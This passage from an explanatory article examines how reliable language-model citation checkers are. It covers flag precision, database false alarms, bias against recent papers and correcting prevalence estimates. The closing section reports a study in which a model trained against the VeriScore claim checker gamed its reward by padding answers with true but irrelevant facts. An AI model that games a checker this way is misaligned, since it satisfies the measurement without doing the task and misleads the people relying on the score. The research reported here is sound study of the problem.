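3. Of the 169 flags, 18 are right. That is 10.7%, or roughly one in nine.

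The precision of a flag is the share of flagged items that really are bad. It is low here because good citations outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so even a modest false-positive rate produces more flags than the bad citations do. The same count for other checkers gives:

| Checker | Bad citations caught, of 20 | Good citations flagged, of 980 | Precision of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16.3% |
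| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 151 | 10.7% |
| Identifier lookup only | 4 | 42 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 403 | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 2.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged citations least readily and DeepSeek-V3.2 most readily. Gemini's flags are right about six times as often as DeepSeek's, but it misses half the bad citations. DeepSeek catches as many bad citations as Opus does, but an editor would have to check 706 of the 1,000 citations to find them, which is not much better than checking them all.

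The identifier lookup has the lowest false-positive rate of all, yet its flags are less reliable than those of Opus because it catches so little. What matters is the ratio of the two rates:

> odds that a flag is right = (bad citations ÷ good citations) × (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate)

The first ratio depends on the batch and the second on the checker. As long as error rates stay the same from batch to batch, a checker with a higher second ratio will have more reliable flags in any batch, but their reliability still depends heavily on how common bad citations are.

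The 2% is a working assumption, and it may be too high for published papers. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.39% for arXiv, and at that rate only about one Opus flag in 44 would be right. In a bibliography that a model wrote from memory, 35% of the entries might be invented, and about three in four Opus flags would then be right.

A checker for published papers needs a much lower false-positive rate than any of these. The *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers seems to have achieved this by looking for only one kind of mismatch. If 91% of its 4,046 flags were right, it wrongly flagged about 364 of 97.1 million citations, or roughly one in 270,000.

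### Why database searches raised false alarms

Access to databases, which should help a model judge papers it doesn't remember, raised both detection and false-positive rates for two models. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 make up to five lookups per citation, its detection rate rose from 83.7% to 96.7% and its false-positive rate from 41.1% to 47.8%. The tradeoff was worse for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could call a program that searches several databases. In runs from May 2026, its detection rate rose from 78.1% to 99.0% and its false-positive rate from 12.7% to 43.1%.

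To find out how much the models' habit of flagging a citation after one failed match mattered, the researchers took the language model out. They searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for the title of every citation and applied three fixed rules to the same results:

| Rule | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if at least two lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
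| Flag only if all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The search results were identical, so the differences come only from the rule. Each database lacks many real papers, and they don't all lack the same ones. Requiring all three to agree that a paper is missing removes most false alarms, but it misses every bad citation that combines a real title with wrong details. A better rule would also flag a citation when a database record contradicts it, such as by listing different authors, and would have a person check any citation missing from only one database.

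A checker can wrongly flag a real paper if the database has no record of it, or if the checker treats a failed request as "no record found". Requests fail when a database is unavailable or rejects the access key. The database Semantic Scholar rejected the researchers' key during the study.

Searching doesn't always lead to a high rate of false alarms. The researchers also tested GPT-5.1 with the search program on 341 ChatGPT citations that Walters and Wilder had checked by hand. Its false-positive rate was 4.5%, compared with 47.0% on the main benchmark. The real works in this set were mostly journal articles that the databases cover well.

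### Papers newer than the training data

Models that judge from memory make a similar mistake with recent papers, which they may never have seen. Eight of the twelve models wrongly flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025. Llama 4 Maverick flagged 76.3% of them, compared with 14.6% of real papers from 2021 to 2023. Fifteen of 18 checkers flagged all 35 real preprints from February 2026.

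The rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 held steady on the 2024–2025 papers, at 7.3% and 12.0%. Their training data may have included records of these papers. But Opus accepted 84% of the real papers whose authors it couldn't name, which suggests that it doesn't reject papers just because it can't recall them.

Reminders about the knowledge cutoff helped some models more than others. GPT-5.1 stopped flagging real recent papers, but only because it abstained on 94.4% of the recent citations. It also abstained on 52.7% of the older ones, which it had judged without the reminder. Sonnet 4.6 abstained more selectively, on 48.9% of recent citations and 8.7% of older ones, and its false-positive rate on the recent papers it still judged fell from 18.6% to 9.7%.

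Authors who cite new or poorly indexed work therefore run a higher risk of being falsely accused, however carefully they prepare their bibliographies. On average, the 18 checkers flagged 44% of the real papers from one machine-learning conference, ICML, and 9% of those from another, CVPR. None of the benchmark's ICML entries has a DOI, while all of its CVPR entries do.

### Which errors should count

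In four of the 14 kinds of error, the cited paper is real but some of its details are wrong. The four are a wrong conference, a preprint cited as a published paper, an author list with names left out without any indication, and a preprint with both the venue and the year wrong. Together they make up about a quarter of the bad entries.

Kim and colleagues scored 20 checking set-ups by the correlation between their verdicts and the labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When all 14 kinds of flawed citation counted as errors, a two-stage system scored highest, at 0.941, and the researchers' own program, bibtex-updater, scored 0.738. When a flag on any of the four inaccurate kinds counted as a false alarm instead, bibtex-updater scored highest, at 0.688, and the two-stage system scored 0.668. The two-stage system's score fell further because it had flagged 99.3% of the citations in those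 four kinds, while bibtex-updater had flagged 59.7%. Sixteen of the 20 set-ups changed rank.

Conferences also disagree on what counts as a hallucinated citation. ICML 2026 told its area chairs to count a citation as hallucinated only if they could find no document with a similar title. ICLR 2026 also counted citations with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". A conference that wants to penalize made-up citations should choose a checker by its score under the narrow definition, while a copy editor needs one that flags all 14 kinds of error.

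### How far the benchmark's figures carry over

The researchers created most of the errors artificially, by altering real citations or having a model invent papers. Only 108 came from documented cases. Artificial errors can leave traces unrelated to whether a citation is accurate. A simple classifier that used only surface features, such as the length of each field and the number of authors, caught 46.8% of the citations in the four inaccurate categories, with a false-positive rate of 4.5%.

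The benchmark's mix of errors also differs from the mix found in practice. Of 72 documented cases that the researchers classified, 40 were wholly invented papers, which most models catch more easily than swapped authors, so detection rates could be higher on real submissions than on the benchmark. The ChatGPT citations support this for some models. Sonnet 4.6 caught 96.1% of the invented works among them, but Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 34.5%. False-positive rates varied as much as before, from 2.9% to 86.0% across four models.

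An audit also found that the benchmark had wrongly labelled 52 real papers as bad. When three language models voted on these papers, the majority was right about only 32.7% of them, so relying on the vote would have repeated most of the errors.

A measured error rate can also go out of date. The researchers ran Opus 4.7 in May and again in September 2026, with the same model name, prompt and settings. Its detection rate rose from 75.2% to 90.6%, and its false-positive rate from 7.2% to 15.4%. If 2% of citations were bad, the share of its flags that were correct would have fallen from about one in six to one in nine, without the user changing anything. Error rates also depend on the prompt's wording. On a sample of 150 citations, a shorter prompt cut GPT-5.1's false-positive rate from 58.0% to 21.2%. The models' ranking barely changed across four prompts, so the benchmark is more useful for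 choosing a model than for predicting how many false alarms it will raise.

### Two-stage checking and human review

The best results come from a system that uses a language model only for the difficult cases. First, bibtex-updater searches several databases and marks each citation as verified, bad or uncertain. A language model then examines the uncertain ones, using up to five lookups. With Sonnet 4.6 as the language model and unresolved citations counted as flags, the system detected 99.0% of bad citations, with a false-positive rate of 3.7%. On a separate set of 831 entries, the false-positive rate was 5.8%.

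If 2% of citations were bad, between a quarter and a third of bibtex-updater's flags would be right. Kim and colleagues call these results an upper bound because they developed the tool alongside the benchmark. They also included a real paper in the benchmark only if at least two databases confirmed its title, which favours any checker that searches databases.

This selection also makes it hard to tell what the second stage adds. Of the 1,119 citations, bibtex-updater passed 237 to Sonnet, which flagged 151, cleared 2 and left 84 unresolved. Flagging all 237 would have changed the verdict on two citations. The second stage did more on 152 real biomedical papers, where bibtex-updater reached a verdict on only 29%. Judging by the figures, Sonnet cleared about 96 of the other 108. The false-positive rate was 18.9%, so the low rate on machine-learning papers doesn't carry over to other fields.

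Even with the better figures, people would have a lot of flags to check. A conference with 10,000 submissions and 50 citations in each has 500,000 citations. If 2% are bad, the two-stage system would produce about 28,000 flags and Opus alone about 84,500.

Human review can turn weak flags into fairly reliable findings. Suppose reviewers uphold 95% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones. They would confirm about 20 of the 169 flags from Opus, and 17 of those would be right. These rates are invented for the example because the benchmark study didn't measure how well people review flags, and reviewers who trust the checker too much would do worse. Reviewers also can't recover the two bad citations that Opus never flagged.

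Kim and colleagues advise against rejecting papers automatically or using flags to screen authors for misconduct. A flag means the details didn't match the records, which isn't evidence of the author's intent. They recommend showing authors which databases the checker searched and what each returned, and clearing the flag as soon as an author supplies a working identifier.

### Correcting a total

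A checker whose individual flags are unreliable can still help to estimate how many items in a batch are bad. Suppose a checker with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% flags 15% of a large batch. If t is the true share of bad items, then

> share flagged = detection rate × t + false-positive rate × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives

> t = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)
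>
> t = (0.15 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.0625

The true rate is 6.25%, less than half the reported rate. In a batch of 1,000, about 56 flags would be right and 94 wrong.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to scores that language models give to other models' answers. In one of their examples, a judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. Its uncorrected score is too high for models whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for models above that, so it understates the gap between a weak model and a strong one.

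The correction assumes that the two error rates are known, but in practice researchers estimate them from a sample labelled by people, and those labels must be right. If the rates in the 15% example came from 100 good and 100 bad items, the formula in Lee and colleagues would give a 95% confidence interval from zero to about 12%, however large the batch. When few items are bad, nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, so labelling more good items would narrow the interval most.

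The checker must also make mistakes at the same rates in the new batch as in the labelled sample, though the share of bad items can differ. If the false-positive rate in the new batch were 15%, there might be no bad items in it. The change in Opus 4.7 shows how large this problem can be. If 2% of citations were bad, the September version would flag 16.9% of all citations. A researcher who corrected that figure with the error rates from May would estimate that 14.3% were bad.

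*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such mismatches distort the corrected result more when the checker is weak, because the formula divides by the difference between the checker's two rates. For DeepSeek-V3.2 that difference is only 0.209. When few citations are bad, an error of one percentage point in its false-positive rate would shift the corrected result by almost five points. If the two rates were equal, the flags would contain no information and the formula would divide by zero.

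Like Zhao and colleagues' count of excess unmatched citations, a corrected total doesn't identify the bad items. In the 15% example, the correction implies that about 56 of the 150 flagged items and about 6 of the 850 unflagged ones are bad. Because the correction uses only totals, someone who wants to remove the bad items still has to check the items individually.

### Training a model to satisfy a checker

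Error rates measured on one set of outputs may not hold once a model has learned to produce outputs that the checker accepts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with the claim checker VeriScore. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Their full scoring rule was

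> reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that VeriScore finds support for. R is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the untrained model's answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. λ is the weight on detail, and μ is the weight on overall quality. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

In an early experiment, the model answered a question about Leon Wildes by saying that he is an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore rated the response highly, although the response hardly answered the question.

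To see which parts of the reward prevent this, the researchers trained the model with different combinations. They tested each version on six sets of questions, where another language model, GPT-4o, compared its answers with the untrained model's:

| What the reward included | Precision of claims | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the untrained model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
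| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision produced the least preferred answers. It raised its score by adding general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Including quality in the reward lowered precision a little but made the answers slightly better than the untrained model's. When the researchers increased the weight on detail, the problem partly returned.

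The gain in precision from 45.0% to 68.1% was also measured with VeriScore. Chen and colleagues used a faster version of VeriScore for training and the original for testing. The two versions use different language models, so the trained model is less likely to have merely learned the quirks of one of them. But both versions split answers into claims and search the web in much the same way, so they probably share some blind spots. If training favoured false claims that VeriScore tends to accept, VeriScore's error rates would be worse on the trained model's answers than on the untrained model's, and a correction based on the old rates would not account for this. Measuring the new rates would require people to check a sample of the trained model's answers, which the researchers didn't do because of the cost.
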